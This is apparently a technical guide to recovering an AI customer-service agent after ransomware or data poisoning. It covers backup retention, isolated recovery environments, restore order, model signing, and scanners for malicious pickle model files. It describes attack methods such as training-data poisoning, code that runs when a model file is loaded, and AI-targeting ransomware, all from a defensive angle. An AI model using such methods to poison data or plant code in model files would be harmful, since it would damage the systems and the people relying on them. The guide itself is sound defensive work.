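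An intruder who can't delete the locked copies may still be able to switch off the backup job and wait for them to expire. If each copy is kept for 30 days, the last one expires a month after the job stops. The backup system should therefore raise an alarm when an expected copy fails to arrive, and send the alarm where production administrators can't silence it.

### How long to keep the copies

Suppose the shop makes a locked copy of its training data every night and keeps each copy for 30 days. An attacker poisons the data on day 0, and the staff find out on day 75.

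| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −1 | The shop makes its last clean copy |
| 0 | The poison enters, and that night's copy contains it |
| 29 | The last clean copy expires |
| 75 | Staff discover the poison. The oldest surviving copy is from day 45 |

On day 75 the shop has about 30 copies, and all of them are poisoned. The storage has worked as its supplier promised, and every copy opens, matches its hash and has an intact lock.

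The formula given earlier, (*d* − *c*) + *b*, covers the time to discovery and one interval between copies. The last clean copy also has to outlast the investigation, because on the day of discovery the staff don't yet know which copy is clean. If the investigation takes a period *i*, the shop must keep each copy for a period *r* such that:

*r* > (*d* − *c*) + *i* + *b*

The retention period must therefore be longer than the time needed to discover and investigate the problem, plus one backup interval. If discovery takes 75 days, investigation takes 14 days and backups run nightly, the shop has to keep each copy for more than 90 days.

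If staff put a legal hold on every surviving copy the day they discover the problem, no copy expires while they investigate, so the retention period doesn't have to allow for that time. The hold has to cover every copy because staff can't yet tell which ones matter. It can't bring back a copy that somebody has already deleted.

Mandiant reports how long network intrusions go undiscovered, which it calls dwell time. The median in its 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities, the median was 122 days. Cases involving a hidden access tool called BRICKSTORM averaged 393 days. The table applies the formula to these figures, again assuming nightly copies and 14 days of investigation.

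| Type of intrusion | Time to discovery | Keep copies for more than |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all cases | 14 days | 29 days |
| Median espionage case | 122 days | 137 days |
| Average BRICKSTORM case | 393 days | 408 days |

A 30-day retention period just covers the median case, so it would fail in up to half of all cases. Ransomware alone is often quicker. In one quarter of 2024, two of the three most active groups averaged less than 24 hours from break-in to attack, according to Veeam's 2025 report.

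Mandiant's median is probably too short for poisoning. In 44% of its ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers, but attackers who poison a model have no reason to announce it. There seems to be no comparable median for poisoning, so the shop has to choose a long period without much evidence.

The shop can keep backups for more than a year without storing every nightly copy by thinning them to one a month after the first 30 days. For these older backups, *b* is 31 days instead of one, so the latest clean copy may be a month older than the poison. This often makes no difference for the weights. Storing twelve different versions of the 140 GB weights would take 1.7 TB and cost about €34 a month at the assumed price. Twelve full training checkpoints would cost about €235 a month.

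Companies need to keep logs for as long as they keep backups. Mandiant warns that companies that keep logs for 90 days, a common practice, can't find out how a longer intrusion began. If a company keeps backups for a year but logs for only three months, it may have a clean backup and be unable to tell which one it is.

### Does immutability protect against poisoning?

Locking a backup doesn't remove errors already in the data, though sellers of locked storage sometimes suggest that locked copies are clean. Snowflake, which sells a cloud data platform, says that if an agent, person or attacker drops, truncates or corrupts a table, its locked backups leave "a clean copy" out of reach. That is true for a dropped or emptied table if a copy from before the deletion hasn't expired. For a corrupted table, it is true only if the copy was made before the first wrong value was written. If an agent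 has been writing wrong refunds into a table for six weeks, the newest locked copy contains almost six weeks of wrong refunds.

A lock prevents tampering with a backup after it is made, but it doesn't ensure that the data was sound when it was copied. AWS says that deletion protection keeps a recovery point available, and that separate checks are needed to show whether it is safe to use.

Locked copies still help against poisoning. Without them, an attacker who altered the training data could alter the archive to match, leaving engineers nothing to compare the data against. With a locked copy from January, an engineer can see which records had changed by April, even if someone has also edited the live table's history. The comparison may help to date the poisoning, although deciding which changes are malicious is much harder.

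The lock also preserves bad copies. Even after the shop learns that its March copies are poisoned, it can't delete them until the lock expires, and an administrator might restore one by mistake a month later. Staff need to record that these recovery points are unfit for use, and the restore software has to check that record.

### Locked copies and the duty to erase personal data

The retention formula favours long periods, but data protection law can require earlier deletion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data, and the company normally has a month to respond. If a customer makes such a request in April, the shop can delete the person's conversations from its live systems but not from a copy in compliance mode.

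Regulators have been fairly practical about personal data in backups. Britain's data protection regulator, which applies almost the same rules as the EU, accepts that data may stay in backups until the normal schedule overwrites it. Until then, the company must put the data "beyond use" by not using it for any other purpose, and must tell the customer clearly what will happen to the backups. The Danish authority is stricter and expects companies to delete data from backups where this is technically possible. It is unclear how this applies to compliance mode, since the company chose the technology that made deletion impossible. A company that locks personal data for 400 days should be able to explain why 100 days would not be enough.

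Restoring an old backup also restores customer records that were erased after it was made. The shop can keep a list of completed erasures, with as little as a customer number in each entry, and repeat the deletions after every restore before the agent can read the data. The list has to be stored outside the recovery point, because the copy in a February backup would not include a request made in April. It also has to be as well protected as the recovery point.

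Another method is to encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and destroy that key on request. The locked copy stays intact, but that customer's records in it become unreadable. This conflicts with the earlier advice on protecting keys from deletion. The shop would need a way to destroy one customer's key that an intruder couldn't use to destroy all of them, and it would also have to delete that key from any backups of the keys.

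Neither method removes what a model has already learned. If the shop trained its model on the customer's conversations, the model may still reproduce some of them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in a 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities should judge each case. A locked copy of old weights could therefore count as personal data.

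The simplest way to reduce the conflict is to give different parts different retention periods. Containers, prompts, product manuals and the returns policy contain little or no personal data, so the shop can lock them for well over a year. Conversations and orders need a shorter period that the shop can justify. If that period is 100 days, backups run nightly and an investigation takes two weeks, poisoned conversations that go unnoticed for more than about 85 days will leave the shop with no clean copy to restore.

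## Rebuilding after ransomware in an isolated environment

Once the shop has copies that an attacker couldn't delete, it can restore them in an isolated recovery environment and check the restored systems there before customers use them. A standby site that continuously copies the live systems is not a substitute, because it may have copied the attacker's changes too.

### What makes an environment isolated

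*Isolated Recovery Environments* (Rye, 2025) lists the requirements in detail. Rye works for Mandiant, which sells advice on building such environments, but most of the requirements follow from how intruders move between systems.

- No account works in both places. The environment has its own user directory, and administrators control it from a dedicated workstation inside it.
- The two places have no tools or services in common, including name servers, backup software, storage and encryption keys. In nearly half of the ransomware intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 report, attackers used legitimate remote management tools to switch off security controls and keep their access.
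- No network link stays open. Data enters in one direction only, either in short sessions or through a data diode, a device that can't pass anything back.
- Nobody logs in day to day. Staff enter only in an emergency or for checks, under a documented procedure.
- The environment has its own place for checking restored machines and removing whatever the attackers left on them.

Rye describes checking restored machines in a yellow zone, where they can't communicate with each other and an administrator can reach them only through a console, much like sitting at the machine with a keyboard. Machines that pass move to a green zone, which is ready for production.

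This works well for a single database server. The shop's agent is harder to check because the machine running the model has to query the retrieval store and the order database. Staff can examine each part alone in the yellow zone, but they can test the whole agent only in the green one. If the agent uses a supplier's model over the internet, staff also have to either open one outgoing connection to that supplier or run the test with a model whose weights they hold.

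### Physical disconnection or logical isolation

A company can separate the environment by leaving out the cable or by relying on accounts and network rules.

| | Physically disconnected | Logically isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, with dedicated hardware and staff | Lower |
| Speed | Recovery can take days | Faster |
| Strength | Strongest against remote attackers | Depends on the settings |
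| Likely failure | Outdated copies, or malicious files on a disk that staff carry in | A forgotten login or network rule |

The cost, speed and strength ratings follow TechTarget. Rye adds that a cloud environment is quicker to set up and easier to test than an on-premises one, but that renting cloud space doesn't isolate anything by itself. In AWS's design, the recovery environment is a separate account with no trust relationship with production, no network path to it and no internet-facing machines.

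Physical disconnection is more expensive when the isolated environment has to run models, because they need accelerators, the specialised processors (usually GPUs) that do their arithmetic quickly. The 140 GB model from earlier needs at least two. At the assumed €2 an hour each, keeping two all year costs about €35,000, and the shop would use them only for a few days of drills. Logical isolation in a rented account, with the weights also on an offline disk, is probably the better choice for a company of this size, though a hospital or a power company might decide differently.

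### The order of restoration

*Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016), NIST's main guide to this work, is ten years old. It recommends that investigators learn roughly what the attackers are after, and how they keep their access if they mean to keep it, before recovery starts in earnest. Otherwise the company may rebuild a system that the attackers can still enter. Starting early can also alert the attackers that they have been noticed, though this matters less once they have demanded a ransom.

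NIST also publishes practical guides on damaged data. According to WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities, SP 1800-25 covers protecting assets, SP 1800-26 covers detection and response, and SP 1800-11 covers recovery. The recovery guide, *Data Integrity* (McBride, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), includes how-to instructions.

None of these guides gives an order for restoring the parts of an AI system. The sequence below combines their principles with AWS's procedure and the dependencies between the parts of the shop's system.

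1. Contain the attack. Staff disconnect infected machines, put holds on all locked backups and cancel the agent's access at outside services. If they only disconnect the servers, an intruder who has copied the agent's key to the payment provider can keep using it from elsewhere.
2. Preserve evidence. Staff save logs, disk snapshots and, where possible, the contents of memory, which disappear when a machine loses power. A team short of accelerators may be tempted to wipe the encrypted servers and reuse them, and would destroy the evidence needed to date the break-in.
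3. Rebuild identity services, meaning the directory of users, the name servers and the certificates that machines use to recognise each other. Staff should install these afresh, because an old copy of the directory can bring the attacker's accounts back.
4. Restore storage and catalogues. The table metadata has to match the data files, and staff must correct any production addresses in it before running a query.
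5. Rebuild containers from trusted sources, after checking their signatures. A build that downloads libraries will fail without an internet connection, so the shop needs its own stored copies of them.
6. Restore data and weights. The order database and documents come before the search index, because the index derives from the documents. If staff restore an index from a different night, the agent may search for passages that no longer exist.
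7. Replace all secrets, such as passwords, keys and access tokens. Restored settings files and notebooks bring old secrets back with them, and one missed key can let the attacker in again.
8. Run the whole pipeline, from a customer's question to a refund, against a dummy payment service. With the real one connected, a test could pay out money.
9. Reconnect in stages. The agent might first only answer questions, then propose refunds for a colleague to approve, and only later issue them itself. If somebody leaves the old agent running, two agents may handle the same request.

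In AWS's approach, the team investigates the attack, checks backups and rebuilds empty infrastructure at the same time, but restores data only after somebody has approved a recovery point. AWS's rule for where each part comes from is "Infrastructure is code. Data is backup. Credentials are new." Rebuilding infrastructure from code assumes that the attackers didn't change the code repository. If they did, the team has to find a trustworthy copy of the code first.

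A recent attack on a group of British schools shows why identity services are rebuilt so early. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026) reports an investigation by Bitdefender, which sells security software. On 10 September 2026 the attackers accessed credentials stored in the schools' backup infrastructure. On 14 September they took steps to keep their access, including creating two hidden administrator accounts by separate routes. On 19 September they linked three user directories and spread one account's access across the schools. They encrypted 37 machines in all.

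A copy of the directory from 15 September would therefore probably have contained the hidden accounts. An earlier copy might not be clean either, because Bitdefender couldn't determine how the attackers first got in. Bartock and colleagues warn that an attacker who still controls an account that manages a restored directory will keep access after the recovery.

### What AI systems add

Ransomware written for AI systems now exists. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, describes a program that targets about 180 file types, including weights, training checkpoints, datasets and search indexes. Clark, who works for the cloud security vendor Sysdig, estimates that rebuilding a company's fine-tuned model (a general model trained further on the company's own data) costs $75,000 to $500,000, mostly for repeated experiments and engineers' time. If the training data was on the same machine, the company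 has to reconstruct the data first.

Encrypted model files can be restored if the company has a backup, although Clark also writes that they can't be. Later in the article he says that a backup returns the company to its last clean snapshot, and that it loses any training done since then. He doesn't describe any victim's recovery, so the cost range is an estimate. SC Media's *JADEPUFFER agentic ransomware returns, targets AI assets with ENCFORGE payload* quotes Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, who wants companies to be able to recover evaluation data, model registries and provenance records as well as the models.

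The same attackers collected cloud keys, database logins and access tokens from the machine they entered and tried them on other services. An AI agent often holds many such credentials because it uses many services. Clark recommends keeping the keys for suppliers' models out of the environment where the exploited tool runs (Help Net Security, *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure*, 2026). That would also leave fewer secrets to replace after an attack.

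A recovery environment without accelerators can still test a model, but slowly. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the computer has to read nearly all the weights from memory. An ordinary server that reads 200 GB a second needs at least 0.7 seconds per token for 140 GB of weights. If the agent's answers in the 200 refund tests average 150 tokens, the tests need 30,000 tokens, which would take nearly six hours at that speed. Processing several answers at once would shorten this. Such a server could confirm that the restored agent works, but it couldn't serve the shop's customers. A compressed version of the model would run faster, but its score might differ because of the compression alone.

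Some older model file formats can also contain code that runs as soon as a program loads the file. Code in notebooks, documents in which data scientists mix code with notes, usually runs only when somebody starts it, but start-up scripts saved beside the notebooks run automatically. Staff should therefore first open these files on a machine in the yellow zone that has no keys and no network access. A clean malware scan isn't enough, because the scanner may not recognise malicious code written for one company.

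Schedulers, the programs that start jobs at set times and often restart those that fail, are a further danger. A scheduler restored from a ten-day-old backup may start every job missed since the backup was made. These could include the intruder's job, a retraining run that occupies every accelerator or a clean-up task that deletes the files staff have just restored. Deleting a malicious container may not help, because the scheduler will start another if its settings call for one. Staff should restore the scheduler with all jobs paused, compare its job list with the one in the code repository and switch on each job by hand.

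### How long it takes to restore 500 TB

Suppose the shop has 500 TB of backups, mostly recorded calls, product images and training checkpoints. The time for each task is 500,000 GB divided by the task's speed.

| Task | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1 GB/s | 5.8 days |
| Copying | 10 GB/s | About 14 hours |
| Scanning for malware | 2 GB/s | 2.9 days |

If staff scan files as they arrive, the restore takes roughly as long as the slower of the two tasks, copying or scanning. With the slow connection, copying takes longer, and the restore takes 5.8 days. The tenfold faster connection only halves that to 2.9 days, because scanning is then the slower task, unless the shop also buys more scanning capacity. Five scanners working in parallel at 2 GB/s each would match the fast connection's speed and cut the total to about 14 hours.

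The shop may also have to copy everything twice. Rye expects that some companies will move restored systems from the isolated environment back to a rebuilt production site. At 1 GB/s, that takes another 5.8 days. AWS avoids the second copy by rebuilding production inside the recovery environment and then redirecting customers to it. The recovery environment must then be large enough to run the business, and the shop needs a new isolated environment for the next attack.

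To answer customers, the agent needs only its weights, container, prompts, documents, index and memory, and the order database. Suppose these make up 1 TB of the 500 TB. The next table assumes the 10 GB/s connection, one scanner and no overlap between stages. The hours for the other three stages are guesses that should be replaced with times measured in a drill.

| Stage | All 500 TB first | Serving model first |
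|---|---|---|
| Rebuild identity services | 6 h | 6 h |
| Copy | 13.9 h | 2 min |
| Scan | 69.4 h | 8 min |
| Replace secrets | 2 h | 2 h |
| Test and reconnect | 4 h | 4 h |
| Total | About 4 days | About 12 h 10 min |

When the shop restores everything first, copying and scanning take almost nine tenths of the time. Copying and scanning take only ten minutes if it restores the serving model first, and the work on accounts, secrets and tests then determines the RTO. In that case, the slow connection would add only 15 minutes. The shop can restore the other 499 TB over the next few days, but it can't retrain its model during that time.

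Even so, 12 hours is three times the shop's four-hour RTO. If identity services were already installed in the recovery environment, the total would be a little over six hours. Neither figure includes time to investigate the attack. The owners should either accept a longer RTO for ransomware than for a failed disk or arrange for people to do the agent's work in the meantime. Bartock and colleagues want recovery plans to include approved workarounds for this case. For the shop, these could be a printed returns policy and a few staff authorized to approve refunds.

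### What a useful drill measures

According to Rye, many companies discover in their first exercise that their instructions are out of date or their backups incomplete. He suggests full-scale exercises every three or six months. He also says that the isolated environment isn't for disaster recovery testing, which seems to contradict this advice. Presumably he means that staff may rehearse their response to an attack there but should test for power cuts and similar failures elsewhere, since every extra use risks breaking the isolation.

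In a realistic drill, the team works without the systems it couldn't use during an attack. The organiser gives the team a date for the supposed break-in and forbids production logins, company email and the internal chat, because intruders may be reading them. Someone who didn't write the recovery instructions should carry them out. The team chooses a recovery point and restores the serving model and a sample of the remaining data. The organiser then confirms that the recovery machines have no route to production before the team runs the agent.

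| Measurement | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Time for each stage, including waits for approval | Identifies the stage that governs the RTO |
| Copying and scanning speed on real files | Replaces the supplier's figures in the estimate |
| Items missing from the backup | Each one could stop a real recovery |
| Score on the stored refund tests | A low score suggests that some parts don't match |
| Old keys that still work | Each is a way back in |
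| Age of the restored data | Gives the work lost, for comparison with the RPO |

If a 5 TB sample takes 40 minutes to copy, the speed is about 2.1 GB/s and the full 500 TB would take 2.8 days. This estimate is reliable only if the sample resembles the rest of the data, because millions of small product images copy much more slowly than a few large checkpoints, and files in cheap archive storage may take hours to become readable.

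In their ransomware example, Bartock and colleagues track the percentage of affected systems the team has restored in each 12-hour period. This measure suits office computers but can mislead for an AI service. The shop could have 95% of its machines back and no working agent if the remaining 5% are the ones with accelerators.

### Recoveries on the public record

No public account seems to describe step by step how a company restored an AI system after ransomware. The nearest case with a timeline is Blue Yonder, an American company whose software, according to The Stack, forecasts demand and orders stock for retailers. Most of the dates below come from Blue Yonder's *Cybersecurity Incident Update* (2024), and the Sainsbury's entry comes from ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers*.

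| Date in 2024 | State of the service |
|---|---|
| 21 November | Ransomware disrupts the services that Blue Yonder hosts for customers |
| 23 November | The company has no timeline for restoration |
| 26 November | Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, says its service is back |
| 1 December | Several customers are back |
| 12 December | A "significant majority" of affected customers are back |

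The recovery therefore took at least three weeks, and some customers were still waiting at that point. Blue Yonder hasn't said in these updates how it restored the service, which backups it used or whether the attackers encrypted any forecasting models. It also declined to say how many customers the attack affected, so outsiders can't tell how many "a significant majority" is.

The supermarket Morrisons switched to manual ordering, and many of its shops ran short of fruit and vegetables. It later told Cybersecurity Dive that it had recovered quickly and that its own backup system was working well. A customer of a hosted AI service can't speed up the supplier's restore, so how much business it loses depends on its own fallback.

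The British Library has published far more about its recovery, though its case involved ordinary IT. Ransomware struck the library in October 2023, and it published its review, *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack*, in March 2024. According to TechRadar's *The British Library suffered a cyber attack last year*, the library had secure copies of all its digital content, and its main difficulty was infrastructure. *Learnings from the British Library Cybersecurity Report* explains that the library couldn't simply restore its backups to new machines, because that would have brought back the weaknesses the attackers had used. Some of its software also seemed too old to recover.

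The library was still restoring systems more than two years after the attack, according to *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026) by Databarracks, which sells backup services. The library was also modernising its systems during that time, so the two years include more than restoration. Still, the case suggests that a company with perfect backups can wait a long time to recover if it has nowhere safe to run them. An AI company could face the same problem if it had a full set of weights but no spare accelerators, or if its model ran only with software libraries that nobody maintains.

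### What European law requires of financial companies

Article 12 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU to separate restoration from production. A company that restores backups with its own systems must use systems that are "physically and logically segregated" from the source system, according to the text reproduced in Advisera's *Article 12*. It must also protect the systems it uses for restoration from unauthorised access and test its restoration procedures periodically.

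DORA doesn't define "own systems" or "source ICT system". *DORA038*, an answer from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), explains that the rule concerns systems that the company fully controls and is fully responsible for, and that these must not be directly connected to the main system. An environment that meets Rye's requirements would probably satisfy this. A second account with the same cloud supplier may run in the same building as the first, and EIOPA's answer doesn't settle whether it would count as physically separate.

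The article also requires companies to set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function, and to check and reconcile their data after a recovery, according to The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.12*. All but the smallest must keep redundant computing capacity. Central counterparties, which stand between buyer and seller in financial trades, face a much stricter rule. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 12.3*, their plans must allow them to recover every transaction at the time of disruption, which amounts to a recovery point objective of zero.

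Article 12 has no separate rule for AI. A bank that depends on a model to detect fraud would presumably have to include the model in these plans and accelerators in its redundant capacity.

### Tests for a complete recovery

The agent may be answering customers days before the recovery is complete. In their ransomware example, Bartock and colleagues consider recovery complete when the ransomware is gone, staff have closed the route it used and all affected systems are back. *Data Integrity*, from NIST's NCCoE, adds that recovered data should be accurate, complete and free of malware. The shop can turn these conditions into tests that somebody carries out and signs.

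- Investigators know how the attackers got in, or have replaced everything they could have used. A search for the attackers' known tools and accounts finds nothing, and monitoring continues after the team stands down.
- Every old password, key and token fails when staff try it, including those at the payment provider and the model supplier.
- Each restored file matches the hash in the manifest, and each table has the expected number of rows.
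- Orders and refunds agree with the payment provider's own records up to the recovery point. Staff have re-entered later transactions or listed them as lost.
- The agent gets about 188 of the 200 refund tests right, as it did before the attack.
- The scheduler runs only jobs that are in the code repository.
- With the old environment switched off, everything still works. If something breaks, a restored part was still using an old address.
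- The new system has made its own locked backup, and staff have restored that backup successfully. Until they have, a second attack could cost the shop everything it has done since the first.

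## Checking that files, models and containers are authentic before restoring them

Before starting a restored agent, the operator has to check whether each file is unchanged, who produced it and whether it is safe to load, because a lock on the backup doesn't show that its files are genuine. A file can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, it may be unchanged since an attacker uploaded it, or a trusted colleague may have signed it without noticing that it contains harmful code.

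### Is the file unchanged?

To check a file, a program recomputes its hash and compares it with the one in the recovery point's manifest. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Most of the time is spent reading the file, so checking the shop's 140 GB of weights at 1 GB per second takes about two minutes and 20 seconds.

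A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because a failing disk or an interrupted copy can also cause one. Staff can fetch the file from another backup and check whether that copy matches.

The hash comparison is unreliable if the intruder could also change the reference hash. If the shop keeps its manifests in the same folder as the weights, somebody who replaces the weights can also write the new file's hash into the manifest, and the check will pass. The shop should keep its manifests under the separate recovery account, locked like the backups, with a copy offline. The checking program also has to come from a clean machine, since a tampered program could report a match for any file.

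A hash can only detect changes made after it was computed, so the training software should record one as soon as a run finishes instead of leaving this to the nightly backup. For training data, the NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only ledger of every change, so that no single party can rewrite the history unnoticed.

### Who produced it?

A digital signature links a file to the holder of a private key, because only that key can produce a valid signature. The signer uses the key to compute the signature from the file's data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

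Models are awkward to sign because they consist of many files, some very large. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a problem with each of the two older methods. If the publisher signs each file separately, somebody can combine validly signed files that don't belong together, such as last year's tokenizer and this year's weights. If the publisher packs everything into one file and signs that, they have to sign and distribute the whole package again to correct one line of the configuration.

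*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that avoids both problems. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published it in June 2025.

1. The signing program computes a hash for every file in the model and lists the hashes with the file names. The list can cover weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets.
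2. The program signs the list, so one signature covers all the files.
3. It saves the list and the signature together in a small separate file, which usually sits beside the model. The model's own files stay as they were.
4. After a restore, the verifying program checks the signature on the list. It then hashes the restored files and compares the results with the list.

In Red Hat's demonstration, an engineer signs a model, deletes its configuration file and reruns the check, which fails with a "signature mismatch". The check can therefore show whether a restored model has missing or altered files.

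Unlike a bare hash, the signature can safely be stored next to the model, because an intruder can't forge a new one without the private key. But staff need to know from a separate source whose signature to expect. If they take the public key from the restored folder, an intruder could have signed a doctored model with a different key and left the matching public key there. If the private key was on a server the intruder controlled, every signature made since the break-in is doubtful.

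Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, lets developers sign models without keeping a permanent private key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training job obtains a certificate that names the job or the developer and is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate also go into a transparency log, a public record to which entries can be added but not removed. With this record, the company can still check the signature on a year-old backup even though the certificate has expired. Because the log is kept outside the company, investigators can also list every model signed in the company's name during the intrusion and compare that list with the training runs that took place.

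The signature comes with proof that its entry is in the log, so staff can check it in an isolated recovery environment if they stored the log's public keys there beforehand. A company that doesn't want its signing activity made public can run a private log, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains. It should not give its production administrators access to that log, because an intruder using their accounts may be able to tamper with it.

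An intruder could replace the shop's current model with the one from two years ago, which has a known weakness. Because the same team signed the old model, its signature is still valid, and staff can detect the swap only by comparing the model's hash with the one in the manifest. They therefore need to check both the signature and the hash.

Many models are unsigned. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. Sigstore's signing package was still labelled "alpha" in October 2025. If a publisher doesn't sign its models, the shop can sign them itself on arrival, but that only shows that nobody has changed them since.

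### Can loading the file run code?

Some model file formats contain little besides a large table of numbers. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls these data-based formats. Code-based formats contain instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer runs as it loads the file.

The best-known code-based format is pickle, the standard way to save objects in Python, the main programming language of machine learning. A pickle file is a small program that can call almost any function available to Python, using values chosen by whoever created the file. Model software needs some of this freedom to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use it to steal passwords or delete files before anyone uses the model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about the format back to 2011.

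Safetensors, a file format that the model-sharing company Hugging Face released in 2022, stores the weights and a description of their layout. It contains no instructions for a program to carry out, so an attacker can't hide code in the file that runs when the weights are loaded. Other files in the same folder can still contain malicious code. Some models come with their own Python scripts, for example, and an altered script can run an attacker's code even if the restored weights are safe.

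The number of pickle files in a company's backups depends largely on the backups' age. Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of the popular repositories on Hugging Face in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one includes repositories of every age, but an archive that goes back several years probably resembles the earlier group. Training checkpoints are also likely to be pickled, because PyTorch, the most widely used training software, saves with pickle by default. A company that serves its model from safetensors may therefore still have hundreds of pickled checkpoints.

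Since version 2.6, PyTorch has reduced the danger by default, allowing pickle files to use only a short list of functions. A container with an older version loads pickle files without this restriction unless the shop's code turns it on, so restoring an old container can remove the protection. The restriction also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues found that, among 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, 15.4% had at least one model it wouldn't load. Staff in a hurry will be tempted to switch it off, but they should do so only on an isolated machine that holds no keys.

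They can also convert the model on that machine by loading the pickle once and saving the weights as safetensors. The new file has a different hash, so it needs its own signature and manifest entry. Kellas and colleagues note that publishers often leave the old pickle beside the converted file, where it remains a risk.

### How much do scanners catch?

Scanners check model files for harmful instructions, usually without running them. Most compare the functions a file refers to with lists of dangerous or permitted functions. This is difficult to do well because harmless models sometimes use functions that an attacker could also use.

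Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested several tools, including their own ModelShield, on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files that Kellas and colleagues had collected. ModelShield runs the model and records what the model does to the computer.

| Tool | Malicious files caught, out of 84 | Harmless files flagged, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
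| PickleScan | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 |

Of the 37 files that ModelShield missed, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, and many of these only printed a message. Nine others needed software or an operating system that the test machine lacked. Ali and Case don't count any of the 37 as classification errors, which is fair as a description of their tool. But those nine still matter to a team restoring a model, because a file that does nothing on the test machine can cause harm in production.

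The results also vary greatly between collections of files. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites in the spring of 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan detected 29% of these, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. Fickling had been nearly useless on the first collection. The 41 are the models that ModelShield caught, so the comparison leaves out any that it missed.

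False alarm rates vary just as much. PickleScan wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless files in the table, but 25.1% of 706 harmless models in a test by Qin and colleagues. Their own scanner, DITTO, follows a file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then classifies them by purpose. On a benchmark they built themselves, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones.

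A file may have no warning because no scanner examined it. Qin and colleagues identified 9,544 pickle models on Hugging Face, of which 685 had no valid scan result. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that scanners on the site labelled some malicious test files "not a pickle" or "not a model", which a hurried reader could mistake for a pass.

Scan results are easier to interpret for the shop than for a public site because the same software wrote all the shop's checkpoints. A scanner will probably flag either all of them or none. If it flags only one checkpoint out of 76, or reports a function in one that doesn't appear in the others, that file deserves a close look.

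### Restoring an old container or rebuilding it

Container images have had hashes and signatures for longer than models have. An image consists of layers of files, and a list gives the hash of each layer. The image's digest is the hash of that list, so changing any file changes the digest. Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool for containers, signs the digest. A team that restores an image by its digest gets either that exact image or an error.

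The shop also needs a build attestation to check where the image came from, because a digest doesn't show this. A build attestation is a signed record from the build system of the source code and instructions it used to produce the image with that digest. Cosign can attach such records to the image, as Sigstore's *Cosign Bundle Specification* describes. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, defines what the record should contain and grades how hard it is to forge.

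One of SLSA's examples is the attack on Codecov, a company that makes tools for testing software. The attackers used leaked credentials to upload an altered program to the location customers downloaded it from. An attestation would have shown that the program hadn't come from the expected build. The same check would expose an image that an intruder pushed to the shop's image store with a stolen password. The check is weaker against an intruder inside the build system, as in the SolarWinds attack, where the build added the malicious code. SLSA's higher levels make this harder by requiring better protection of the build system. No level covers the quality of the source code, and an image's level doesn't apply to the libraries it contains.

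Once staff know that an old image is authentic, they still have to decide whether to use it.

| | Restore the old image | Rebuild from source |
|---|---|---|
| Library versions | The ones the shop tested with the model | Often newer, so answers may change |
| Known vulnerabilities | Includes those discovered since the build | Fewer, if the build uses corrected versions |
| An intruder's changes | Come back if the image contains them | Disappear, unless they are in the source code or a library |
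| What staff have to trust | The stored image and its recorded digest | The source code, the build system and each library |
| Work before use | Little | Building and testing |

A flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit shows why the age of restored software matters. Many AI systems depend on the toolkit because it lets containers use a machine's graphics processors. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) reports that an attacker could use the flaw to break out of a container and take full control of the machine running it, and gives the flaw's severity as 9.0 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the official record of the flaw, lists every version up to 1.17.7 as affected. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* likewise lists only versions before 1.17.8 as vulnerable.

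Suppose the shop restores a server from a machine image made in June 2025. The image is genuine and its hash matches, but the restored server still has the flaw. Rebuilding every container wouldn't remove it, because the toolkit is installed on the server itself, outside the containers. The danger is greatest during a recovery, when staff may be using that server to start containers they don't yet trust.

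Staff should compare the software in each restored image with a current list of known vulnerabilities. The list in the backup is as old as the image, so they must bring a new one into the isolated environment.

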